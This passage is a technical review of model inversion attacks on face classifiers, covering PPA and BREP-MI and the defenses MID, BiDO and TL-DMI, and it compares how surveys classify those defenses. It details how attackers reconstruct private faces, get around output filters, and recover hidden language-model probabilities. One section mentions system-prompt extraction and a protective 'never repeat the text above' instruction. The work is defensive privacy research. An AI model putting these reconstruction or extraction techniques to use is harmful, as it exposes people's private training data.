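# Training-time and inference-time defenses against model inversion, and the threats each one fits

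## What model inversion recovers and what the attacker can see

Model inversion is a privacy attack in which someone with access to a trained model uses it to reconstruct the private data it learned from, or at least the features typical of one class in that data. Face recognition is the usual example. A company trains a classifier on photographs of its staff, with one class per person, and then sells access to the classifier or loses the model file in a breach. The company doesn't release the photographs, but anyone with access to the classifier can search for images that it assigns to a given employee with high confidence. If the search succeeds, the resulting image looks like that employee. Defenders can change either how they train the model or what the deployed model returns. Judging either kind of defense requires knowing how the attack works and what the attacker can see.

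Several other privacy attacks are easy to confuse with model inversion. In membership inference, as *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (2016) defines it, the attacker already has a record and tries to determine only whether the model was trained on it. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Model Inversion Attacks*, distinguish two more. In model stealing, the attacker queries a model many times and trains a copy on the answers, to obtain the model rather than its training data. Gradient inversion typically happens in federated learning, where many devices train a shared model by sending in gradients (the parameter changes computed from each device's data), and the attacker reconstructs a device's data from the gradients it sent.

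Researchers use the names of these attacks inconsistently. Wu, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Inference Attacks*, found papers that use "model inversion" for attribute inference, which means guessing one missing field in a person's record from the other fields. This usage is understandable because the term began with attribute inference.

### From a gene to a face

*Privacy in Pharmacogenetics* (Fredrikson, Lantz and colleagues, 2014) studied a linear regression that predicts a patient's dose of the blood thinner warfarin from age, height, medical history and two genetic markers. The attacker has the model, some background on the patient, the patient's stable dose, and statistics on how common each value is in the data. To infer one of the markers, which comes in only three combinations, the attacker runs the model with each combination, checks how well the predicted dose matches the real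 one, and weights the result by how common the combination is. Choosing the best match beat guessing from the frequencies alone by up to 22 percentage points. The attack also did about 4% better on patients in the training data than on others, which suggests that the model leaks information about those patients in particular.

A photograph has too many possible values to try them all, so in 2015 Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart used a search instead, in *Model Inversion Attacks that Exploit Confidence Information and Basic Countermeasures*. The attack starts from a blank image, computes the gradient (here, the direction in which small pixel changes most raise the model's confidence in the target person), changes the image slightly in that direction, and repeats. They tested it on small classifiers that identified 40 people from greyscale photographs, then showed crowd workers each reconstruction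 beside five real photographs. For the simplest classifier, workers answered correctly 75% of the time overall, and picked out the target up to 87% of the time when the target was in the line-up.

The pixel search did not carry over to deep networks. In *The Secret Revealer*, Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2019) repeated it against three deep face classifiers, and an independent classifier recognised essentially none of the results. The target models assigned the images to the right person, although a human would see only meaningless patterns. Deep networks give high scores to far more images than there are faces, so an unrestricted search finds an image that is not a face.

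### How the modern image attack works

The fix is to search only among images that look like faces. The attacker takes an image prior, a generator trained on public photographs, which turns a list of random numbers (a latent code) into a realistic face. The search then adjusts the code and leaves the pixels to the generator. Zhang, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, write the general objective like this:

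$$z^* = \arg\min_z \; \mathcal{L}_{\text{id}}(T(G(z)), c) + \gamma\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{prior}}(z; G)$$

Here $z$ is the latent code and $G$ the generator, so $G(z)$ is a candidate face. $T$ is the model under attack, and $T(G(z))$ is its list of scores for that face. The attacker's target class $c$ is normally one person. The identity loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{id}}$ is small when $T$ gives class $c$ a high score. The prior term $\mathcal{L}_{\text{prior}}$ is small when the image looks realistic, and the weight $\gamma$ sets how much realism counts relative to identity. The attacker searches for the code $z^*$ that minimizes the weighted sum, and $G(z^*)$ is the reconstruction.

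*The Secret Revealer*, which introduced this approach to deep networks, weights the identity loss instead, which gives the same trade-off. Its prior term comes from a discriminator, a second network that learns to tell generated images from real ones. Adding the generator raised attack accuracy (the share of reconstructions that an independent classifier assigns to the targeted person) from zero to between 28% and 46%, depending on the target model. As a control, faces produced from the public data alone, without the target model, scored zero, so the identity in the reconstructions came from the target model.

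The standard attack today is the Plug & Play Attack (PPA), from Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2022). Earlier attacks often trained a generator for each target model. PPA reuses a ready-made generator, usually StyleGAN2 trained on FFHQ (70,000 face photographs from Flickr), against any face classifier. The attack has three stages.

1. **Sampling.** The attacker draws 2,000 random codes (5,000 for models with more classes), turns them into faces and runs them through the target model. For each person under attack, the 200 codes with the highest scores go forward.
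2. **Optimisation.** Each code then takes 50 to 70 gradient steps that raise the target person's score. At every step the attack crops the image at random before the target model sees it, so that a face has to score well in many slightly different versions.
3. **Selection.** The attacker crops each finished image 100 times, more severely than before, averages the scores, and keeps the 50 images whose scores hold up best.

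By the end of the search, the target model gives nearly every image a score close to 1, including faces that look nothing like the person. Heavy cropping tends to lower the scores of those faces but not those of good likenesses, so the last stage uses it to select the final images. When Struppek and colleagues skipped this selection, attack accuracy on one face classifier fell from 94% to 80%.

The choice of identity loss mattered even more. The usual loss for classifiers is cross-entropy, and its gradient with respect to the target class's raw score is $y_c - 1$, where $y_c$ is the model's confidence in that class. At a confidence of 0.99 the gradient is already down to $-0.01$, so the search stalls while the face may still be wrong. PPA uses the Poincaré distance, which comes from hyperbolic geometry:

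$$d(u,v) = \operatorname{arcosh}\left(1 + \frac{2\,\|u-v\|^2}{(1-\|u\|^2)(1-\|v\|^2)}\right)$$

In this formula, $u$ is the model's vector of raw scores divided by the sum of their absolute values, and $v$ is a vector with 0.9999 in the target class's position and zeros elsewhere. As the length of $u$ approaches one, the denominator shrinks towards zero, which keeps the distance steep near the goal and gives the search a gradient to follow. Replacing this distance with cross-entropy cut attack accuracy from 94% to 76%.

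PPA also drops the prior term, which is equivalent to setting $\gamma$ to zero. The generator alone keeps the images realistic enough. A discriminator would pull the images towards the public photographs and away from the private ones, and adding one lowered attack accuracy to 79%.

This pipeline relies on the target model's outputs at every stage: it uses scores to choose the starting codes, raw scores to guide the search, and scores again to select the final results. A defense can work by degrading the scores at any of these stages. Researchers have since built stronger attacks with the same basic design, such as PPDG, which also fine-tunes the generator during the attack, and IF-GMI, which adjusts the generator's intermediate features as well as its input. But PPA is still commonly used for comparison, including in *Confidently Wrong* and *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a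 Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026).

### A likeness, usually not a copy

Most of the image attacks above try to produce images that represent a class, rather than extract a stored photograph from the network. Struppek and colleagues compare their attacker to a sketch artist, who draws a face from what the model has learned about a person. *Label-Only Model Inversion Attacks via Boundary Repulsion* (Kahla, Chen and colleagues, 2022) defines the goal as a "representative point" of the class, and *Variational Model Inversion Attacks* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2022) aims for a varied set of realistic images that describe the class.

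With PPA, there is probably no latent code that produces an exact copy of a private training image, because those images are tight crops of faces and the FFHQ generator produces whole heads with backgrounds. The likeness can also be partial, since a classifier can tell one person from several hundred others using only a combination of features that nobody else shares, and it may never learn the rest of the face. In comparisons by Struppek and colleagues, older attacks sometimes recovered a beard or a pair of glasses and little else.

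The attack is still harmful if a stranger can recognise the person in the recovered image, even when no such photograph exists. But because the attack recovers what all the photographs of a person have in common, the defender has to hide those shared features. This is harder than hiding any one photograph, because the classifier needs the shared features to identify the person.

### Four levels of access

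An attacker with **white-box access** has the model's weights and can compute exact gradients with little compute. Because the attacker can run a private copy offline, they can make unlimited attempts without being noticed. PPA assumes this level of access, which can come from a leaked file or a dishonest cloud host.

**Black-box access with scores** means that the attacker can send inputs and read the confidence for each class, but cannot see inside the model. The attacker can still estimate the gradient by changing the input slightly and watching how the scores change. Fredrikson and colleagues tried this in 2015 on images of about 10,300 pixels, and each step needed about two queries per pixel. Recovering a face from their simplest classifier still took only about a minute, but they estimated 50 to 80 days per face for the two larger ones. Searching over a few hundred latent variables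 instead of thousands of pixels makes the attack far more practical. *Privacy Leakage on DNNs* (Fang, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) describes later black-box attacks that estimate gradients or use heuristic search, and another approach that trains a second network to map scores back to images.

With **label-only access**, the service returns just the name of the predicted class, so the attacker has no confidence score to raise. BREP-MI, an attack by Kahla and colleagues, needs only these labels. It starts from any code whose image the model labels as the target person, samples points on a small sphere around that code, and queries the model for their labels. Points with the wrong label show where the class boundary lies, so the attack steps away from their average direction. Once every point on the sphere has the right label, it enlarges the sphere and repeats the process, moving towards the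 middle of the class, where the most typical faces should be. The attack takes 10,000 to 16,000 queries per person. That is not a large number for an automated client, though a rate limit could make the attack slow or conspicuous.

Kahla and colleagues compared attacks at all three levels on the same face classifiers, using small images of 64 by 64 pixels. These are the attack accuracies:

| Private dataset | White-box (KED-MI) | Scores (LB-MI) | Label only (BREP-MI) |
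|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 82% | 1.7% | 76% |
| PubFig83 | 62% | 2% | 66% |
| FaceScrub | 48% | 0.5% | 36% |

The absurd-looking result in the middle column is due more to LB-MI, which has no generator to keep its images realistic, than to the scores. An attacker who can read the scores can also read off the top label, so they could always run BREP-MI and do at least as well as with labels alone. The outer columns are the more important comparison, and they show that losing both weights and scores reduced the attacker's success surprisingly little.

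**Embeddings or intermediate features** are another kind of output, and Zhou and colleagues count access to them as a form of black-box access. Some services return a list of numbers from inside the network that summarises the input, and an attacker can try to reconstruct the input from it. The victim may then be a user whose query was never in the training data. Fang and colleagues count attacks on user inputs and prompts as model inversion too.

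### What the attacker needs besides the model

Every generator-based attack also needs public data of the right kind. For faces, this requirement is easy to meet, because the public images need no labels and, in all these experiments, show none of the people under attack. In *The Secret Revealer*, cutting the number of people in the public set from 1,000 to 100 lowered the attack's accuracy by only seven points at most.

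The match between public and private data matters more. When Struppek and colleagues swapped the FFHQ generator for one trained on 1,336 faces from paintings and other artworks, attack accuracy against the same type of network fell from 94% to 75% on FaceScrub and from 83% to 37% on CelebA. But variety can make up for a poor match. BREP-MI did better against PubFig83 with FFHQ as its public data (80%) than with the 33 leftover identities from PubFig83 itself (66%). PPA's attacker should also know roughly how the private images look, in order to crop and resize the generated ones to fit, but may be able to find this out by trial and error.

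Some attackers have additional information, such as a blurred or partly masked photograph of the victim. In *The Secret Revealer*, a photograph with the middle of the face blocked out raised attack accuracy on one network from 28% to 78%. Part of that gain doesn't depend on the target model, since filling in the blocked area from public data alone reached 34%.

### The usual test bed

Most recent work on defending image classifiers uses two sets of celebrity photographs, FaceScrub and CelebA. FaceScrub covers 530 people and comes as a list of links, many now dead. Struppek and colleagues could retrieve only 37,878 of its original 106,863 images. CelebA has 202,599 images of 10,177 people, from which researchers take the 1,000 people with the most images. That leaves about 64 training images per person in FaceScrub and 27 in CelebA, which helps explain why classifiers do somewhat worse on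 CelebA. The target model is typically a large standard network, such as ResNet-152, that starts from general-purpose weights and is then trained on one of the two sets at 224 by 224 pixels.

Researchers then report three measures, including test accuracy and attack accuracy. Test accuracy is the share of held-out photographs that the target model classifies correctly, and it shows how much a defense reduces the model's accuracy in ordinary use. For attack accuracy, an independent classifier called the evaluator judges the reconstructions. The evaluator is usually an Inception-v3 network trained on the same private photographs. It has to be a different network from the target because reconstructions can exploit quirks specific to the target, and even then it is only a stand-in for a human judge. A good defense keeps test accuracy high and lowers attack accuracy. For an undefended ResNet-152,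 *Confidently Wrong* reports 96.4% test accuracy and 85.9% attack accuracy under PPA on FaceScrub, and 91.8% and 73.3% on CelebA.

Feature distance is a check on attack accuracy. A network converts the reconstruction and the target's real photographs into feature vectors, and feature distance is the distance from the reconstruction to the nearest photograph. Larger distances mean better protection. One version uses the evaluator's features and another uses FaceNet, a separate face-recognition network. The FaceNet distances are easier to interpret because they can be compared with distances between real photographs. Two photographs of the same person in FaceScrub are 0.63 apart on average, and PPA's reconstructions come within about 0.72 of a real one. This comparison makes the attack look slightly better than it is, because the 0.63 is an average over all pairs while the 0.72 counts only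 the closest match.

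## How defenses are sorted by stage and by attacker access

A training-time defense changes the data, loss, architecture or optimiser, and its effect remains in the released weights. An inference-time defense changes a trained model's outputs before the user sees them, for example by adding noise to the scores. In their 2024 survey, Zhou and colleagues sort defenses by this distinction and say that training-time defenses typically deal with white-box attackers, and inference-time defenses mainly with black-box attackers.

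Pairing a defense's stage with the attacker's access correctly reflects that an output filter can't protect training data from someone who has the weights. The pairing is less useful for training-time defenses, which can work against attackers with or without the weights, and it doesn't show how well any defense works.

### Four published schemes

Zhou and colleagues subdivide the two stages differently for each kind of data. For image models, their training-time group includes noise during training, limits on what the network learns about its inputs, and decoys that mislead the attacker, while their inference-time group consists of changes to the scores. For language models, the inference-time group also includes changes to how the model picks its next word. According to its abstract, a later revision compares defenses by what the model exposes, what the attacker knows and how the defender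 deploys the model, which is closer to what a defender needs.

Fang and colleagues, whose revised survey covers work up to 30 April 2026, sort defenses by what the defender changes. Their first class, Model Output Processing, covers noise, purification (removing output detail that an attacker could use) and filters that block sensitive text. Robust Model Learning covers fine-tuning and changes to the training procedure, the architecture or the training data. They tie the classes to attackers more firmly than Zhou and colleagues do, describing output processing as "constrained to black-box scenarios" and robust learning as the response to white-box attackers. Of the 18 defenses they tabulate for image models, 11 fall under robust learning, including seven of the nine published since the start of 2024.

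Two broader surveys don't pair stage with attacker access. Wang and Luan (2026), in *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era*, keep the two stages and add a third class for defenses that operate after deployment, such as software that monitors for suspicious queries. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Learning Model Inversion Attacks and Defenses*, sort defenses by technique instead of stage. Many of the defenses they list protect the gradients that devices share in federated learning, rather than a finished model.

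| Survey | Sorts by | Classes | Link to attacker access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | When the defense acts | Training-time; inference-time | Training-time typically for white-box, inference-time mainly for black-box |
| Fang and colleagues | What the defender changes | Model Output Processing; Robust Model Learning | Output processing for black-box only; robust learning for white-box |
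| Wang and Luan | When the defense acts | Training-time regularisation; inference-time obfuscation; detection and perturbation after deployment | None |
| Yang and colleagues | Technique | Feature perturbation; gradient pruning; gradient perturbation; differential privacy; encryption; model or architecture changes | None |

Because the schemes sort by different properties, the same defense can fall into different classes. Yang and colleagues give differential privacy, which limits how much one record can affect the result, its own class. Wang and Luan put it under training. Fang and colleagues put it in both of their classes, because a defender can add noise to the training gradients or to the finished model's scores.

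### What an attacker with the weights can skip

An output filter runs after the model, so an attacker who has the model's weights can skip it. Suppose a company trains a model $T$ and adds a filter $F$ that blurs its scores. A customer who sends the input $x$ receives $F(T(x))$. An attacker who has the weights can run $T$ on their own machine, read $T(x)$ and compute gradients through $T$ without running $F$. If the company ships the filter in the same file as the model, the attacker can delete it. Fang and colleagues conclude that output processing is generally unsuitable for open-source models and for models that run offline on someone else's hardware.

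A training-time defense replaces $T$ with a different model, $T'$. The white-box attacker then holds $T'$, and the black-box attacker gets answers computed with $T'$, so the defense can affect both. A filter on the outputs, by contrast, is only for black-box attackers.

How much of the protection extends to black-box attackers depends on how the defense works. If the network never learned some detail of the private faces, an attacker can't recover it through gradients or queries. Some defenses also make the attacker's search harder. LoFt, as Fang and colleagues describe it, compresses the features that reach the final layer and passes them through a function whose gradients can shrink towards zero. The compression limits what any attacker can learn, but the vanishing gradients mostly hinder attackers who use gradients. BREP-MI, the label-only attack by Kahla and colleagues, doesn't use the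 model's gradients. A training-time defense that relied mainly on making gradients less useful could therefore be weaker against black-box attackers than against those with access to the gradients.

Inference-time defenses also leave some black-box attacks unblocked. A service that returned wrong labels would be useless to its customers, so designers of output filters usually try to preserve the predicted label. One defense that adds noise to the scores is explicitly constrained to keep the label, and the standard purifier's training loss includes a term that rewards keeping it. When the label is preserved, an attacker who needs only labels gets the same information with or without the filter. This gap is serious because BREP-MI, a label-only attack, did almost as well on CelebA as a white-box attack.

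Black-box attackers can also recover information that a service withholds. Some language-model services hide the probabilities of the next word but let customers add a bias to any word's score. Fang and colleagues explain that an attacker can find the smallest bias that makes a given word the top choice, which reveals how far the word's score was below the top score. Repeating this for other words recovers their probabilities.

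Wang and Luan point out that an attacker who steals a copy of the model can run model inversion on it without any usage limit. They also warn that attacks which recover the model's internals can defeat defenses that only restrict outputs. A copy trained on filtered answers probably inherits some of the filter's distortion, so the filter may still help, but a patient attacker who starts with black-box access may eventually gain more.

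### When the secret is not in the weights

All of this assumes the attacker wants the training data. Some attacks that researchers count as model inversion target a user's input instead, and the argument about filters changes for those attacks.

In some systems, a phone runs the first few layers of a network and sends the resulting features to a server, which runs the rest. If the phone adds noise before sending, the server receives only the noisy features. Even with the weights, the server can't compute the clean features without the user's photograph, which is what it is trying to recover. Noise added at inference time therefore gives some protection against a white-box attacker here, though it may not be enough, since the server can still search for an image whose features come close to the noisy ones. Fang and colleagues classify noise on transmitted features as output processing, which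 they describe as limited to black-box scenarios.

*Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* (2026) considers how to protect a language model's hidden states, the vectors that pass between its layers. This may be easier at inference time than during training. With a finished model, the defender only has to choose the shape of the noise, and can optimise it against a fixed objective. A privacy penalty added during training is harder to use because many different arrangements of the hidden states satisfy the penalty's other constraints equally well, and training tends to drift among them. Preventing this drift takes a stronger penalty or direct limits on the hidden states, and either would probably harm the model's predictions more than the inference-time noise does.

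A defense isn't stronger just because it acts during training. Label smoothing trains a classifier on softened labels, and Fang and colleagues report that its usual form makes models more vulnerable to inversion, and that only a negative setting, which does the reverse of softening, protects them. By contrast, an inference-time step that randomly alters the explanations a graph model releases made one attack no better than guessing.

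Results also vary a lot within a single defense, so knowing the stage, and even the name of the defense, leaves much of the protection unexplained. Zhang and colleagues trained models with different settings of the same defense. Among models with similar test accuracy, those that were more confident about strangers' faces were harder to invert.

### Defenses that are hard to place

The word "training" causes some of the confusion about which stage a defense belongs to. A purifier is a small network that rewrites a classifier's scores before the service returns them, and the defender must train it, often against a simulated attacker. But this training doesn't change the classifier's weights, so anyone who steals the classifier gets it without the defense. Zhou and colleagues and Fang and colleagues both correctly treat the purifier as a defense on the outputs.

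Zhou and colleagues are less careful in classifying a text defense that combines a model's word representations with information about the letters in each word. They list it under inference-time obfuscation, but the letter information comes from an extra layer whose weights must be trained, and the rest of the model has to learn to use that information.

In **transfer learning**, the defender first trains the model on public data, then uses the private data to adjust only the last few layers. Zhou and colleagues call this a training-time defense. Fang and colleagues also place it under robust learning, but in a subclass called robust fine-tuning, which they present as an alternative to interfering with training. The fine-tuning label could mislead a company that already has a finished classifier. If every layer has learned from the staff photographs, fine-tuning the last few won't remove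 what the others learned. The company would have to start again from a model trained on public data. The same subclass also includes a defense that does start with a finished private model, and fine-tunes it to steer attackers towards public faces.

Zhou and colleagues and Fang and colleagues classify label smoothing as a training-time defense, while Wang and Luan classify it as inference-time obfuscation because it narrows the gaps between confidence scores. The effect shows in those scores, but the defender makes the change in the training loss, and it stays in the weights. Wang and Luan are also referring to the usual form, which softens the labels and increases leakage. Temperature scaling, which divides the raw scores by a constant before they become probabilities, is more of a borderline case, since a provider can apply the constant in the service or build it into the last layer's weights.

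**Differential privacy for graph models** is the clearest case of misclassification. Zhou and colleagues list DP-SGD, a differentially private training algorithm, as an inference-time defense for graphs. They describe it as clipping gradients and adding noise to the final prediction, but it adds noise to the clipped gradients at every training step. Wang and Luan classify it as a training-time defense, as do Fang and colleagues. The mistake could lead a reader to expect to switch DP-SGD on in a running service, when it requires retraining the model.

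For graphs, Fang and colleagues list noise on the adjacency matrix, the table that records which nodes are linked, under output processing, although the matrix is an input. They list a very similar defense, randomly flipping links in the training graph, under robust learning. If the attacker has the weights, protection depends on which graph the network trained on. If the defender adds noise only when the model answers queries, the weights were still trained on the real links.

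**Protective text in a system prompt** fits neither stage. A system prompt is the instructions an operator gives a language model before the user's message, and some attackers try to recover it. One defense adds a sentence telling the model never to repeat the text above. Zhou and colleagues discuss this under training-time defenses, but the operator can add the sentence at any time without changing the weights. The sentence changes the model's input, so it isn't an output filter either. The secret is in the prompt, so someone who steals only the weights doesn't get it.

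The third class proposed by Wang and Luan mixes two kinds of defense, so it fits such cases less well than it might seem to. One kind checks for queries that resemble an inversion attempt and, like an output filter, is useless once the attacker has a private copy of the model. The other builds irreversible transformations into the model's internals, so it remains in any copy of the weights, as a training-time defense does.

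Sorting defenses by technique doesn't avoid these problems. Yang and colleagues classify a defense called PATROL as gradient pruning, even though it protects the intermediate results that devices send to the cloud during inference, when there are no gradients to prune.

### Three questions that sort any defense

Most of these disputes go away if one asks three separate questions about a defense instead of looking for a single label.

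1. **When does the defender apply it?** The answer mostly determines the cost. Fang and colleagues note that robust learning usually means retraining or fine-tuning the model, and that it can reduce accuracy and give unstable results. A provider can put an output filter in front of a model that is already in use.
2. **Is its effect inside the released weights?** If so, the defense also applies to an attacker who steals the file. It has to be the effect that is inside, and not merely a change to the file. Skip connections, shortcuts that let signals bypass some layers, make inversion easier. A method called RepVGG trains a network with such shortcuts and then merges them into ordinary layers before release. Fang and colleagues report that this does little to stop the attack. The reason is probably that the merged network computes the same function as before, so the attacker's gradients with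 respect to the image are the same too.
3. **Can the attacker remove it?** The answer depends on who the attacker is and what they want. A thief can delete a filter from a stolen model, but a server can't delete noise that a user's phone added before sending.

Applied to the cases above, the questions give these answers:

| Defense | When applied | Effect in the weights? | Can the attacker remove it? |
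|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer learning | Training | Yes | No: the frozen layers never learned from the private data |
| DP-SGD | Training | Yes | No: the noise went into every update |
| Negative label smoothing | Training | Yes | Not directly, though a different attack may get around it |
| Purifier on the scores | Inference | No | Yes, with the weights; a label-only attacker can ignore it |
| Noise on features sent to a server | Inference | No | No, if the user's device adds it |
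| Protective text in a system prompt | Deployment | No | Not by deleting it, but clever wording may override it |
| Query monitoring | Deployment | No | Yes, by running a private copy |

A defense marked "no" in the last column can still be weak. Transfer learning keeps private data out of the early layers, but the last layers still learn from it. DP-SGD may add too little noise to hide what all the photographs of one person have in common.

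An attacker can work around a defense without removing it. PPA's change of loss, for example, got past vanishing gradients without touching the classifier. An attacker with the weights has more options, such as replacing a function in the network that blocks gradients. Even a black-box attacker can sometimes undo a defense on the outputs. If the service adds fresh random noise to every answer, the attacker can cancel most of it by sending the same query many times and averaging the answers.

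After a thief steals a model file, the company can retrain its model or add a filter, but neither step changes the stolen copy.

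## Limiting the private information a network learns

The most direct way to build protection into a model's weights is to make the network learn less about the private images. The MID defense penalizes how much the network's outputs depend on its inputs. BiDO applies a similar penalty to the hidden layers, and TL-DMI avoids training the early layers on the private images. All three have lowered attack accuracy in tests, but it is doubtful that reducing information is the reason. Experiments published in 2026 suggest that the kind of feature a network relies on matters more than how much information it holds.

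### A penalty on mutual information

Mutual information measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. It is measured in bits, and one bit is the uncertainty in one fair coin toss. If a classifier gives the same answer for every photograph, the mutual information between its inputs and its answers is zero bits. It would be 10 bits for a classifier whose answer revealed exactly which of 1,024 equally likely photographs went in.

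Wang, Zhang and Jia (2020), in *Improving Robustness to Model Inversion Attacks via Mutual Information Regularization*, reasoned that inversion attacks exploit the dependence of outputs on inputs, so the defender should reduce it. MID trains a classifier $f$ with this objective:

$$\min_f \; \mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{L}(y, f(x))\big] + \lambda\, I(X;\hat{Y})$$

$\mathcal{L}$ is the ordinary classification loss, $X$ is the input photograph, $\hat{Y}=f(X)$ is the model's output, and $\lambda$ sets how much privacy counts relative to accuracy. The sign in front of $\lambda$ has to be plus because training minimises the sum, so a minus would train the network to reveal more about its inputs.

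The penalty splits into two parts:

$$I(X;\hat{Y}) = H(\hat{Y}) - H(\hat{Y}\mid X)$$

$H(\hat{Y})$ is how much the outputs vary across all photographs, and $H(\hat{Y}\mid X)$ is how much they vary over repeated runs on the same photograph. The network can therefore lower the penalty by giving similar outputs for different photographs or by making each output more random.

Computing this exactly for a deep network is impractical, because it requires the joint distribution of images and outputs. MID uses a substitute. It makes one hidden layer random: for each image, the network computes a mean and a variance and draws the layer's values $Z$ from that distribution. Everything after this layer depends on the image only through $Z$, and later processing can't add information about the image, so $I(X;\hat{Y}) \le I(X;Z)$. The right-hand side is still hard to compute, so MID borrows a variational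 bound from earlier work on limiting what a hidden layer retains:

$$I(X;Z) \le \mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p(Z\mid x)\,\|\,r(Z)\big)\big]$$

Here $r$ is a fixed reference distribution, usually a standard normal, and KL measures how far the distribution for image $x$ departs from it. If every image produced the reference distribution, $Z$ would carry no information about any of them. MID lowers an upper bound on the mutual information, but the mutual information itself may be well below that bound and may not fall by the same amount.

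The original MID results are now mostly of historical interest, since the face images were only 64 by 64 pixels and the attacks predate PPA. Wang and colleagues mainly compared MID with differentially private training. On CelebA, they tuned both until test accuracy was about 81%, then ran the attack from *The Secret Revealer*. The reconstructions from the differentially private model kept many of the target's facial features, while those from the MID model looked like almost entirely different people. MID also did better against the black-box attacks they tried, on models ranging from the warfarin regression to neural networks. More accurate models leaked more whatever the defense. Wang and colleagues present MID as a better trade-off between privacy and accuracy and don't claim that it prevents inversion.

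### What the label itself needs

A short calculation shows why no penalty of this kind can remove everything. Take FaceScrub's 530 people and suppose, for simplicity, that each has the same number of photographs. Before the classifier answers, the uncertainty about who is in a photograph is $\log_2 530 \approx 9.05$ bits. Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, limits how much of that uncertainty can remain after an answer that is usually right:

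$$H(Y\mid\hat{Y}) \le h(e) + e\log_2(K-1)$$

$Y$ is the true identity, $K$ is the number of people and $e$ is the error rate. The term $h(e) = -e\log_2 e-(1-e)\log_2(1-e)$ is the uncertainty about whether the answer is right. At 94% accuracy, $e$ is 0.06 and the right-hand side is $0.33 + 0.54 = 0.87$ bits, so the output carries at least $9.05 - 0.87 \approx 8.2$ bits about identity. Since the output depends on identity only through the photograph, it must carry at least 8.2 bits about the photograph.

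For any choice of $\lambda$, training can push the mutual information below 8.2 bits only by making the classifier less accurate. Without reducing accuracy, MID can remove only the information above that level, such as small differences in the scores that reflect lighting or pose.

Removing the surplus may not do much to stop an attacker. A service that returns only the predicted name reveals at most 9.05 bits about each photograph, less than one bit above the minimum. For a classifier of 1,000 people, as in the usual CelebA set-up, a label reveals at most about 10 bits, yet the label-only attack BREP-MI reached 76% attack accuracy on CelebA. The penalty limits what one answer reveals about one photograph, but an attacker can collect thousands of answers about images they choose.

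An accurate face classifier must learn information that distinguishes people, but that requirement doesn't determine which image features carry the information. The classifier could use visible features, such as the shape of a nose, or textures too faint for anyone to see. An attacker needs the visible features to reconstruct a recognisable face.

### BiDO and the conflict with accuracy

Peng, Lan and colleagues (2022) argued in *Bilateral Dependency Optimization* that MID's penalty conflicts with its classification loss, because the penalty reduces the outputs' dependence on the photograph, which the classifier needs to identify the person. To show this, they trained a face classifier with a penalty on the dependence between inputs and outputs. Accuracy fell from about 85% with a penalty weight of 5 to about 0.15%, close to guessing, with a weight of 20. They measured dependence with a simpler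 statistic than mutual information, so the experiment shows that penalizing dependence can severely reduce accuracy, but not how MID behaves at sensible settings.

BiDO, their alternative, moves the penalty from the outputs to the hidden layers and adds a reward:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BiDO}} = \mathcal{L} + \sum_{j=1}^{M} \big[\lambda_x\, d(X, Z_j) - \lambda_y\, d(Z_j, Y)\big]$$

$Z_j$ is the output of hidden layer $j$, and $d$ is a measure of dependence. The $\lambda_x$ term penalises the layers' dependence on the image, and the $\lambda_y$ term rewards their dependence on the label, so that they keep what identifies the person and discard the rest.

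For $d$, the more successful version of BiDO uses the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC):

$$\mathrm{HSIC}(X,Z) = \left\| \mathbb{E}[\phi(X)\psi(Z)^\top] - \mathbb{E}[\phi(X)]\,\mathbb{E}[\psi(Z)]^\top \right\|^2_{HS}$$

The functions $\phi$ and $\psi$ turn an image and a hidden vector into long lists of nonlinear features. The expression inside the bars contains the covariance between each feature on one list and each feature on the other, and HSIC is the sum of the squares of these covariances. The nonlinear features let HSIC detect relationships that an ordinary correlation would miss because they aren't straight lines. With suitable features, HSIC is zero only when $X$ and $Z$ are independent.

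HSIC is also much easier to estimate than mutual information, because nobody has to write out the feature lists. For a batch of $N$ images, the estimate is

$$\widehat{\mathrm{HSIC}} = \frac{1}{(N-1)^2}\,\mathrm{Tr}(KHLH)$$

$K_{ij}$ is the similarity between images $i$ and $j$, $L_{ij}$ is the similarity between their hidden vectors, and $H$ is a matrix that subtracts the averages. The result is large when similar images also have similar hidden vectors.

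In the original tests on CelebA, BiDO with HSIC lowered the accuracy of KED-MI, a white-box attack, from 75.9% to 46.5%, while test accuracy fell from 86.2% to 80.4%. MID had lower test accuracy, 78.7%, and still allowed 69.6% attack accuracy. On handwritten digits, the drop in attack accuracy was larger, from 42.5% to 4.4%, and test accuracy barely changed. BiDO was much less effective against a newer attack with a StyleGAN generator, lowering attack accuracy from 36.9% to 30.3% while test accuracy fell by eight points.

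Peng and colleagues also trained networks with only one of the two extra terms, and the results fit their explanation only in part:

| Training objective (HSIC version) | Test accuracy | Attack accuracy (KED-MI) |
|---|---|---|
| Classification loss only | 85.3% | 62.7% |
| With the input penalty only | 0.8% | 0.7% |
| With the label reward only | 64.7% | 27.5% |
| With both (BiDO) | 76.4% | 31.4% |

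The collapse in the second row confirms that the input penalty must be paired with the label reward. The third row fits the theory less well, because the input penalty is supposed to provide the privacy, yet attack accuracy fell by more than half without it, and adding it mostly restored test accuracy. Some of the fall in attack accuracy is probably because the classifier was worse, since less accurate models leak less. In the other version of BiDO, which measures dependence with constrained covariance, the input penalty worked more as intended. At a test accuracy of about 75%, it reduced attack accuracy from 59.0% to 48.7%.

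As a side effect, BiDO models are weak at recognising inputs that belong to none of their classes, such as strangers' faces. Peng (2025), in *Unknown-Aware Bilateral Dependency Optimization for Defending Against Model Inversion Attacks*, treats this weakness as a security risk. The upgraded version, BiDO+, uses an auxiliary set of outlier images, which are easy to obtain, to improve recognition. The standard test measures the share of outliers that pass a threshold set to accept 95% of genuine inputs. BiDO+ cut that share by 55% compared with the HSIC version of BiDO, at similar test accuracy, and Peng reports that it also resists inversion better.

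### Freezing the early layers

In *Model Inversion Robustness*, Ho, Koh and colleagues (2024) argued that the extra penalties in MID and BiDO conflict with the classification loss, and that BiDO needs an intensive search for settings because it balances three objectives. Their defense, TL-DMI, drops the penalties and uses transfer learning with the ordinary loss throughout.

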